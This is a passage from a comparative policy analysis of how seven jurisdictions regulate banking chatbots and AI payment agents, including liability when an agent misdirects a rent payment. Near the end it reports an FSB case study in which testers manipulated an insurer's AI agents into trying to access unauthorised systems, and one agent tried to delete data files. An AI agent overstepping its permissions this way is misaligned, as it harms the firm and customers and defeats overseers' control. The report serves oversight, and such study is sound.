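An executive can question an AI developer in the same way. She can ask how much notice it gives of updates, whether the bank can stay on the old version, and how often the chatbot gets the bank's own test questions wrong. If the developer won't answer, she can still have the bank run the tests itself, and she has good reason to limit what the chatbot does, for example by stopping it from quoting fees. The model's secrecy is therefore a poor excuse for not asking. It is a better defence if the bank tested the model properly and the developer then changed it without notice.

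Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, reaches a similar conclusion with one important exception. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI might change retail finance by 2030. He describes five roles for people, depending on how much they delegate:

- an operator uses AI as a tool
- a collaborator works on a task together with it
- someone who uses AI as a consultant gets recommendations and makes the decision
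- an approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared
- an observer lets the AI act within set limits and monitors the results.

Mills thinks the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles. It becomes harder to apply to approvers, and observers may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Suppose an AI agent makes 50,000 small transfers overnight within its limits, and 40 of them are wrong. An executive who set the limits and checked the alarms may have done everything reasonable even though customers lost money.

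No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the accountability model, but many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Firms have an obvious interest in such guidance, since a manager who follows it is harder to punish. It would still be useful if it required results. A manager who must know the chatbot's latest error rate would probably have it tested, whereas one who must "have a testing policy" would produce a document.

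Mills also argues that personal accountability can deter firms from treating fines as a price worth paying for growth. This is plausible, but hard to prove. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the great majority of firms reported that the regime had improved behaviour, but firms are unlikely to tell their regulator that it had not.

### Reaching suppliers and AI developers

Supervisors usually oversee a supplier through its contract with the bank. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires many of that contract's terms. A bank stays fully responsible for services it buys. If a technology service supports an important function, the contract must let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving that supplier. A small bank could not win such terms from a large developer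 by itself, but a developer that refuses them will find it hard to sell services for important functions to any EU bank.

The right to inspect a supplier is less useful for a language model than for a data centre. At a data centre, inspectors can check who has access to the servers and whether the backup generators work. A visit to a model developer's offices might not show how often the model misreads a Korean loan contract, which the bank can measure better by running its own tests.

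Korea's Electronic Financial Transactions Act instead treats the fault of a supplier that helps a bank process electronic transactions as the bank's own fault when a customer seeks compensation. The bank can then claim the money back from the supplier. The FSS can also demand documents from these suppliers. A company whose agent helps carry out transfers might well be such a supplier, but the developer of a model that only answers questions about fees probably isn't.

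The EU and the UK can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Under DORA, the European supervisory authorities designate critical technology providers and can question and inspect them. A provider that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The UK's critical third party regime covers only suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

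The first 19 providers that the European authorities designated, in November 2025, include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sell access to AI models along with computing power, but no company that mainly develops language models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The British Treasury had designated nobody by January 2026, a year after the regime began, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay. In July, Mills described how designation works without naming any company that had gone through it, so it is unlikely that any AI developer was under the British regime by then.

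Overseeing the cloud companies protects banks that reach a model through them, but mainly against outages and security failures. A model can still misquote fees while the cloud service runs normally. The British regime has the same limitation because it covers only systemic problems, and a model that misquoted fees at 20 banks would harm thousands of people without threatening the financial system. Mills recommends that the FCA ask the government to extend its powers over suppliers beyond systemic problems. That would be sensible if the FCA used the new powers only for faults that appear at many firms at once, since no single bank can see or fix them.

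### The FSC's plan for agents that move money

AI services in Korea can recommend a payment, but so far a person has had to make it. KakaoBank's latest feature comes close to making the payment itself. Edaily's *"매달 보내던 월세, AI가 먼저 권한다"…금융권, AI 결제 공동 실증도* (2026) describes a customer who pays rent every month. He once had to tell the bank's AI his landlord's name and the amount. Now the AI looks through his last three months of transfers and suggests the rent payment on its own, and he checks the payee and amount and confirms his identity.

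The plan the FSC presented on 1 December 2026 would let agents do more, in stages. According to 김, trials begin in January 2027 in the regulatory sandbox, and the FSC will widen them as it checks the results. 손 (2026) reports in *사람대신 결제하는 AI…‘지급지시업’으로 에이전틱 커머스 길 튼다* that in the first stage, agents can transfer money between a customer's own accounts and change payment dates. In the second, they can also send money to other people and sign customers up for low-risk financial products.

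For example, a customer could ask whether she has enough money for this month's card bill. The agent would compare her balance with the amount due, suggest moving spare money from another account and make the transfer once she approved, as Edaily describes. Transfers between her own accounts are a good place to start, because she still owns the money if the agent picks the wrong account and can usually move it back. But an agent that empties an account the day before a mortgage payment could make her miss it, so the trials should count missed payments as well as wrong transfers.

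The FSC also wants a new licence for businesses that pass on payment instructions but never hold or settle the money. It has not published the terms, but a 2020 bill proposing the same kind of licence set the minimum capital at only 150 million won (about $105,000). The licence matters for accountability because it would bring a company that runs a payment agent under the FSC's direct supervision, even if it isn't a bank. An AI developer that offered such an agent to Korean customers under its own name would presumably need a licence too, but one that only supplied the model to a licensed firm would remain outside the FSC's direct supervision.

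Banks also need a way to recognise an agent and check what it may do. According to 도, the plan includes common standards for an agent's identity, the authority its customer has given it, checks on the terms of each transaction, and the transaction history. A digital "authority token" sent with the agent's orders would state how the customer delegated authority, on what conditions and up to what limit. Financial firms would draft and then test a payment protocol with the Korea Financial Telecommunications and Clearings Institute, which runs interbank payment networks, and the Credit Information Service. Google and Visa are among the companies working on similar controls abroad. If the Korean protocol isn't compatible with theirs, a Korean customer's agent may be unable to pay a foreign shop.

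The planned rules of conduct will also set out who is responsible for accidents. It is already clear that the customer must approve each transaction before the agent carries it out, but the FSC has not yet decided who pays when the agent misjudges something.

The public-private task force under the FSC's vice chairman is to work out the details. Its members come from the FSC, the FSS, related organisations, research institutes and industry, along with private advisers. Who pays is a question for at least three of its five working groups (regulatory reform, conduct standards and risk management), so the vice chairman should make one of them responsible for it. None of the published membership categories is specifically for consumers, although the private advisers could include someone who represents them.

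The trials will start before the law changes, because the FSC does not aim to have a bill introduced until the first half of 2027. The first customers may be better protected than later ones, because the sandbox law puts the burden of proof on the firm. If the new law drops that rule, the burden could return to the customer just as many more people start using agents.

### Agents in MyData

MyData is a Korean service that lets people gather their financial records from different firms in one app. It started in January 2022, and by July 2026 it had 57 operators and about 190 million sign-ups, nearly four per person in the country.

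The FSC's plan of 25 August 2026 would add AI agents to MyData and open it to sole proprietors. The agents would mostly do paperwork. They could request lower rates, refinance loans, and apply for debt restructuring, public loans or relief after a phone scam. Money Today's *MyData Evolves with AI Integration* (2026) reports that an agent may only exercise legal rights and file applications, and may not borrow or transfer money without the customer's knowledge. The customer's advance consent must specify the purpose, scope, method and period. 도 notes that the FSC intends to expand pilots through the sandbox before changing the law.

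Requesting lower interest rates, as the existing sandbox service does, is a task that suits an agent. About 4.07 million customers have signed up, and 162,000 (4%) have had their interest reduced. A refused request normally leaves the customer no worse off, so it makes sense to let software submit requests for everyone.

Refinancing is riskier, because an agent might find a loan that would save the customer 300,000 won a year but overlook the 800,000 won fee for repaying the old one early. If she has two years left on the loan, she ends up 200,000 won worse off. A debt restructuring request can also affect whether she can borrow later. A rule against acting "without the customer's knowledge" is too weak a safeguard for these steps, because a notification sent a minute before a new loan takes effect could satisfy it. The approval that the FSC requires under its December plan would protect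 her better.

### One mistaken rent payment

Suppose the second stage of the trials has begun. A customer uses an agent from a financial technology company to pay rent from her bank account. In January she tells it to pay 700,000 won a month to her landlord, Kim Min-ji, until the end of the year. In March the agent picks the account of her former English tutor, who has the same name.

| Time | What the log shows |
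|---|---|
| 2 January | Customer authorises rent to "Kim Min-ji", up to 700,000 won a month, until 31 December |
| 25 March, 9:00:02 | Agent finds two past payees called Kim Min-ji |
| 9:00:03 | Agent chooses the account ending in 4471, the tutor's |
| 9:00:05 | Screen shows "Rent, Kim Min-ji, 700,000 won" without an account number |
| 9:01:10 | Customer approves with her fingerprint |
| 9:01:11 | Bank sends 700,000 won to the account ending in 4471 |

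Under current Korean law, the customer can ask the bank to correct an error, and the bank must investigate. But the Electronic Financial Transactions Act defines an error as a transaction that does not follow the contract or the customer's instruction, without intent or negligence on the customer's part. She will argue that her instruction was to pay her landlord. The bank will argue that her instruction was the order she approved at 9:01:10, which it carried out exactly.

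The bank has the stronger case here, because it received a properly approved order from another company's agent. If the bank's own agent had made the mistake, the customer could argue that the bank turned a correct instruction into a wrong one while processing it, and the act makes banks liable for processing accidents. Nobody can be sure how a court would decide, because the law was written with human payers in mind.

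Meanwhile, the tutor has to return the money because she has no right to keep it. If she refuses, the customer can turn to the Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation, which helps people recover mistaken transfers of between 50,000 won and 100 million won and deducts its costs from the amount recovered. The customer would probably get most of her money back, but late, and she would still owe the rent.

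Because the payment took place in a sandbox trial, she can also claim against the company that runs the agent. The company would have to prove that it was not negligent, which would be difficult because the log shows that the agent found two people with the same name and didn't ask which one she meant.

Under the FSC's permanent rules, who is responsible for the payment could depend on what the authority token contains. If the token includes the landlord's account number, the payment falls outside the agent's authority, and whoever should have checked the token ought to pay. If it includes only the landlord's name, the payment looks valid because the amount, date and payee all match. The standard should therefore require tokens to include account numbers.

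Requiring customers to approve an agent's payments will prevent many mistakes, but it also gives firms evidence to use against those customers. People who approve payments every day will soon tap without reading. It would be fairer if approval bound customers only to what the screen showed them. In this case the screen left out the one detail that would have revealed the mistake, so the company that designed the screen should pay.

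That company must also be able to afford it. If the licence required only 150 million won in capital, about 214 misdirected rent payments would equal that amount. The FSC could require insurance, or make the bank refund the customer first and recover the money from the agent's operator. The second option is quicker for the customer and gives banks a reason to check agents before accepting their orders.

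### How the UK is approaching agents

British law leads to much the same dispute. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it. Mills points out that the payments rules assume a human approver. So does open banking, the British system for sharing account data and starting payments through other companies' apps. It requires the customer to click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that acts days or weeks after receiving instructions.

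The UK also has no definition of an agent's identity and no register of companies that run agents. When an agent orders a payment, the bank can't tell it from an impostor. Payment companies are developing their own ways to identify agents, but not all of these work together, so an agent that can prove its identity on one network may not be able to on another.

Mills recommends that the FCA lead work on a common framework for identity, consent, control and liability. He would build the standards into open finance, the planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance, investments and loans. He admits that open finance may develop more slowly than AI. The delay could be expensive because agents already start payments on a large scale. According to his review, the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week in February 2026. At that volume,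 misdirecting one payment in 100,000 would mean 1,200 misdirected payments a week.

The review found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few of them know that the usual routes to compensation will not apply. One in five British adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions.

Mills concludes that the existing rules are basically sound. He helped build the Consumer Duty, so his verdict is weaker support for the rules than an outsider's would be. UKTN's *Landmark review of AI in finance presents warning of risk* (2026) quotes FCA chair Ashley Alder defending the same approach. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty apply to autonomous AI, but not to change either.

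*UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in October that the FCA planned a framework for AI agents covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In November the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible whether they built the AI or bought it. A technology company may need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice, whatever the company calls itself. The FCA also plans a "policy sprint" on agents with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

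In its November expectations, the FCA leaves each firm to decide whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and asks it to consider what liabilities it would take on by doing so. Mills predicts that a firm that can't tell who would bear the loss from another company's agent will ignore the customer's advance permission and ask her to confirm every step herself. British customers could then end up approving each payment because their banks are cautious, whereas in Korea the FSC intends to require that approval to protect customers.

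## Comparing the regimes on the same service

The seven regimes are easiest to compare when applied to the same chatbot. Suppose it uses an outside developer's model over the internet and looks up customers' contracts to answer their questions about loans and fees. It plays no part in deciding who gets a loan. The table shows how each regime would treat this chatbot in early December 2026.

| | Must the bank get permission first? | Can it join a trial? | Does the trial lift any rules? | Does AI-specific guidance or law cover generative AI? | Is it binding? | What can follow a breach? |
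|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes, from the FSC | Yes, in the same sandbox | Yes, mainly network separation | Yes | The guidelines aren't; the AI framework act is | Loss of the exemption, fines, compensation |
| UK | No | Yes, with the FCA | Rarely | Yes, mainly through examples of good and poor practice | No, but the Consumer Duty is | Fines, refunds, a penalty for the senior manager |
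| Hong Kong | No | Yes, with the HKMA | No | Yes | No, though the HKMA expects banks to follow it | Orders to fix the problem, limits on the business |
| Singapore | No | Only a general fintech sandbox | Possibly | Yes | No | A worse risk assessment by MAS; penalties if the bank also broke a rule |
| US | No | In some states | State rules only | No, SR 26-2 excludes it | Not applicable | Action for deceiving customers or unsafe banking |
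| EU | No | National AI sandboxes, where they exist | No, but participants can avoid AI Act fines | Yes, the AI Act | Yes | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Japan | No | Only a general fintech trial scheme | No | Yes, a discussion paper | No | An order to improve the business |

Of the seven regimes, only Korea's requires permission in advance, and none sets a maximum error rate. A misquoted fee creates much the same legal problem in all seven because ordinary lending rules still apply.

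The regimes differ more in when someone outside the bank reviews the chatbot. In Korea, this happens before any customer uses it. In the United States or Japan, a supervisor might first learn of it from a complaint or during an inspection a year or two after launch.

The regimes also differ in which companies they cover. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on those models. In most other places, the bank has to negotiate for that information.

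### Why the word "sandbox" misleads

Korea's sandbox lifts a prohibition that banks in most other countries never faced. A bank in Singapore can connect its chatbot to an outside model without seeking permission, as long as it manages the risks. A Korean bank gets permission to make the same connection after months of review, but it may still know no more than the Singapore bank about how often its chatbot is wrong.

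Counting sandbox participants is therefore a poor way to compare how much AI countries test. Korea had designated at least 190 generative AI services by October 2026, while only about 15 firms had joined the FCA's AI Live Testing, but most of the Korean services would have needed no exemption in the UK. If Korea abolishes network separation, new designations could fall close to zero even as its banks launch more chatbots than before.

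The EU uses the word "sandbox" in yet another way. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amendment that year gave them more time. The rules stay in force in these sandboxes, and a participant must still compensate anyone it harms. But if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaching the act. The participant also receives a report at the end, which it can use to show that its system complies.

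Protection from fines would help a bank that isn't sure whether its chatbot only explains loans or also screens applicants. It would do little for a bank whose chatbot clearly only explains them, because few of the act's duties apply in that case. A comparison of two sandboxes should cover what a firm may do inside each one that it could not do outside.

### What the EU's AI Act requires for credit and insurance

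For a chatbot that only explains loans, the act's main requirement is that customers know they are talking to AI. If the bank uses the chatbot to assess whether a person can repay a loan, it becomes high-risk. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* notes that AI for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance is also high-risk. Car insurance, home insurance and loans to companies are not on the high-risk list.

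Banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* (2026) lists credit scoring, fraud detection and money-laundering checks together, and states that the act classifies many such applications as high-risk. This could mislead a bank, because the act expressly excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

A bank's duties depend on whether it is the provider of the system or only uses it. Suppose it rents a general-purpose model and builds its own loan-screening tool on it. The bank is then the provider of that tool and must:

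- manage the tool's risks throughout its life and use suitable data
- write technical documentation and have the tool keep automatic logs
- design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively
- test its accuracy, robustness and security
- assess whether it meets the act's requirements, and register it in an EU database.

If the bank buys a finished screening tool instead, most of these duties fall on the seller. The bank must still follow the seller's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI.

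Before first using such a tool, a bank or insurer must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. For example, a life insurer that wants to base premiums on how far customers walk each day would have to consider the effect on people who use wheelchairs. Customers who are significantly harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision.

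The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also delayed the sandboxes, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore launch its screening tool in November 2027 and avoid many of the duties for as long as it did not significantly change the design. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change, and a bank that rents its model may have to replace it within a year or two.

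Borrowers have some protection in the meantime. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A European lender therefore can't easily avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve", as a Korean bank might try to. A new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers demand a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing.

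### How the AI Act fits existing banking law

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with existing rules for banks and payment firms. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* dates the results to 21 November 2025. The EBA found "no significant contradictions", and Vixio quotes its view that the act complements existing law. But the EBA warned that firms would need to work on combining the two sets of rules.

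The overlap can save a bank some of this work. The act lets banks meet parts of its requirements on quality management, record keeping and monitoring through the internal governance they already need under banking law. The authority that supervises the bank will normally enforce the high-risk rules too, so the bank shouldn't have to explain its credit-scoring system to an AI regulator unfamiliar with lending.

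The EBA compared legal texts, however, and banks don't always do what the texts require. According to Linklaters, the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that only a few had effectively adapted their data management standards to AI. Banks were making inventories of their systems and assessing their own compliance. The postponement gives them time to fix their data and also a reason to delay doing so.

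Four days after the EBA published its findings, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance. Bird & Bird report that both institutions stressed that rules should be proportionate and avoid unnecessary burdens. That principle doesn't determine how much testing a loan-screening tool needs.

### Japan's concern about banks that hold back

The *AI Discussion Paper Version 1.0* (2025) from Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) covers how financial firms use AI, the problems they run into, how some of them have dealt with those problems, and how the FSA itself uses AI.

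The paper also warns of a "risk of not taking on challenges", meaning that a firm that avoids AI may fall behind technologically. Fukuoka and Yamamoto (2025), lawyers at the firm Nishimura & Asahi, highlight this phrase. Supervisors more often warn banks about what could go wrong if they act.

It also fits the agency's approach, which the Financial Services Agency (2025) describes as resolving problems through dialogue so that regulation doesn't unduly discourage firms from taking the initiative. The agency revised the paper after its public-private forum met in 2025. In *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), it still calls its analysis preliminary and invites comments.

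The concern about holding back is strongest where a bank's caution would harm its customers. If criminals use AI to imitate customers' voices and the bank refuses to use AI to detect the imitations, its customers may lose their savings. The concern is weaker for a loan chatbot. A bank that answers loan questions only by phone may lose business, but that mainly hurts its shareholders, and customers who want a chatbot can go elsewhere.

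Firms also seem to be holding back less than when the agency raised the concern. By August 2026, more than 90% of the institutions in the Bank of Japan's survey were using or trying generative AI. Many may still be avoiding customer-facing services, but a supervisor should find out why before encouraging them, because a bank whose chatbot failed its tests is right to wait.

### What supervisors agree on internationally

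The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities and standard-setting bodies around the world, but its decisions are not legally binding. On 15 October 2026 it published 12 recommended practices for financial firms that use AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four on governing AI across the whole firm and eight on managing it from selection to daily use. The 12 practices include assessing the risk of each use, testing performance, keeping people in charge and managing outside suppliers.

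Most of this would be familiar to readers of the guidance from Singapore or Hong Kong. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial market firms, addressed its comments on the draft to Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve and Ho Hern Shin of MAS, who had leading roles in the work. Their authorities have very different guidance on generative AI, so it is encouraging that they could work on one list, but this also suggests that the list is very general.

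The FSB made its advice on AI agents stricter after the consultation. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

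The change was sensible because an employee given a confusing instruction will often ask what it means. DIGIT describes an FSB case study in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

Firms will have to choose carefully what triggers a request for approval. Suppose an agent must ask whenever it pays someone new or sends more than 1 million won. Neither trigger would have stopped the rent payment to the wrong Kim Min-ji, because the tutor was a past payee and the amount was only 700,000 won. A better trigger would be uncertainty about the instruction, such as finding two payees with the same name.

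According to Orrick (2026), the FSB did not design the practices in its June draft for the risks of the most advanced models, although some would help with them. Supervisors in several countries had spent the spring dealing with those risks after the release of Mythos. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that safe adoption of AI will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

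The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, has done less on AI. In November 2025 it discussed how banks were using AI and approved principles for managing risks from outside suppliers (Basel Committee, 2025). In May 2026 it discussed what the most advanced models mean for banks' cyber security, and decided to keep monitoring developments and share what supervisors learn (Basel Committee, 2026).

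The following month the Basel Committee published a report on how countries manage accidental technology failures. An update that makes a chatbot misquote fees could be such a failure. But the report describes existing practices and doesn't set an international standard for testing chatbots.

Supervisors therefore broadly agree on what a well-run bank should do with AI, but not on which of those practices the law should require. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches to governing AI as increasingly divergent, which is accurate about their legal force but less so about their content.

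### What supervisors still don't know

Supervisors can't easily tell whether any of these approaches works, because they don't collect comparable data. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws partly on a survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on how firms use AI, but their definitions of AI varied widely, and a few had none. Most collections were voluntary for firms, and supervisors usually ran them as needed rather than on a regular schedule. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published any totals.

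The regulators knew even less about AI's dangers than about its adoption. Few had data on whether AI was making firms trade or lend in similar ways. Many collected reports of cyber incidents and supplier failures, but often couldn't tell which ones involved AI.

Dependence on a few developers is hard to measure because several companies can sit between a bank and the model. Suppose a bank in Seoul buys its loan chatbot from a local software supplier, one in London rents a model through a cloud company, and one in Frankfurt contracts directly with the developer. All three use the same model, but each bank lists a different company as its supplier. If the developer releases a faulty update, no supervisor can tell from those lists that all three banks are at risk.

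The Financial Stability Board suggests indicators for how critical an AI supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. It also wants countries to use more similar definitions. Agreeing on a definition of AI could take years, but supervisors could already ask each bank for the name and version of the model behind every important service, including services built by other companies. Most banks should be able to find this out, and if a bank can't, there is a problem with its supplier.

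### Permission, principles or detailed law

Advance permission makes most sense for harm that nobody can undo, such as a thief copying customers' records, rather than harm a bank can repair, such as a misquoted fee. The main drawback is delay, which affects customers too. If a chatbot would save 10,000 customers 20 minutes each on the phone every month, a year's delay means they spend 40,000 more hours on the phone. Supervisors may underestimate this drawback because people rarely complain about a service that doesn't exist yet.

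The best argument for principles is that supervisors can revise them quickly. The FSB proposed the idea of synthetic employees in June 2026 and had dropped it by October, whereas the EU had to pass a new law to change a date. But a bank that follows principles may not learn whether it has done enough until something goes wrong, and customers usually can't sue a bank for ignoring guidance.

Customers can rely on detailed law more easily than on principles. A borrower in Frankfurt has a legal right to a human review, so she doesn't depend on how seriously her bank takes a principle about transparency. Law can also bind developers that no financial supervisor oversees. However, legislators have to decide what to regulate years before the rules take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the duties for credit scoring will take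 effect more than six and a half years after the proposal.

A country can combine all three approaches, and most already mix at least two. It could require permission for connections that expose many customers' records and for agents that send money to other people. It could write into law the customer's rights to an explanation, a human review and a refund. Testing methods change too quickly for legislation, so principles would suit them better.

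### Running one chatbot in several countries

Suppose a Korean bank wants to offer its loan chatbot in London, Singapore and Frankfurt as well as Seoul. No jurisdiction is strictest on everything, so the bank couldn't pick the strictest regime and follow it everywhere. Korea has the tightest limits on connecting to outside models, the EU has the most detailed requirements for credit scoring, and the UK has the broadest duty to achieve good results for customers. If the bank applied Korea's network rule everywhere, it would have to buy servers in London that UK rules don't require.

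It makes more sense to share the evidence and handle permissions locally. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) recommends that international firms compare their governance with the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) practices, keep one central inventory of their AI and strengthen their control of suppliers. Skadden sells this kind of advice, but a single inventory is clearly useful because the bank can find every affected service within minutes if the developer announces a faulty update. The comparison with the FSB's practices is only a starting point, because firms that adopt them must still obey local law, as the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes clear.

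Test results don't transfer well between countries because the contracts, fees and languages differ. Suppose the bank asks 300 questions in each of the four markets and finds 24 wrong answers in total, an error rate of 2%. If 21 of the wrong answers came from Frankfurt, the rate there is 7%, while the other three markets average about 0.3%. The bank should report each market separately and delay the launch in Frankfurt.

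Updates are harder to coordinate. The bank may be free to switch to a new model in Singapore as soon as it finishes its own tests, but in Seoul it must first go through the FSC's procedure for changing models. If the Frankfurt version of the service also screens borrowers, the switch could bring that version under the high-risk rules from December 2027. The bank needs to be able to run different models in different countries for a few months, and its contract should require the developer to keep the old model available for that long.

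The bank also has to make sure its local managers have real control of the service. In London, a senior manager may have to answer to the regulators for a chatbot run by engineers in Seoul. If she can't switch it off without asking those engineers, she will struggle to show she took reasonable steps. She should have the authority and the technical means to stop the service in her own market, and the bank should test this while the engineers in Seoul are asleep.

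A bank that finds a mistake in one country should check for it in the others. If Singapore customers complain that the chatbot leaves out an exception in long contracts, staff in London and Frankfurt should test for the same fault that day. Supervisors will probably share their findings eventually, and the bank will be in a better position if it has already found and repaid the affected customers.
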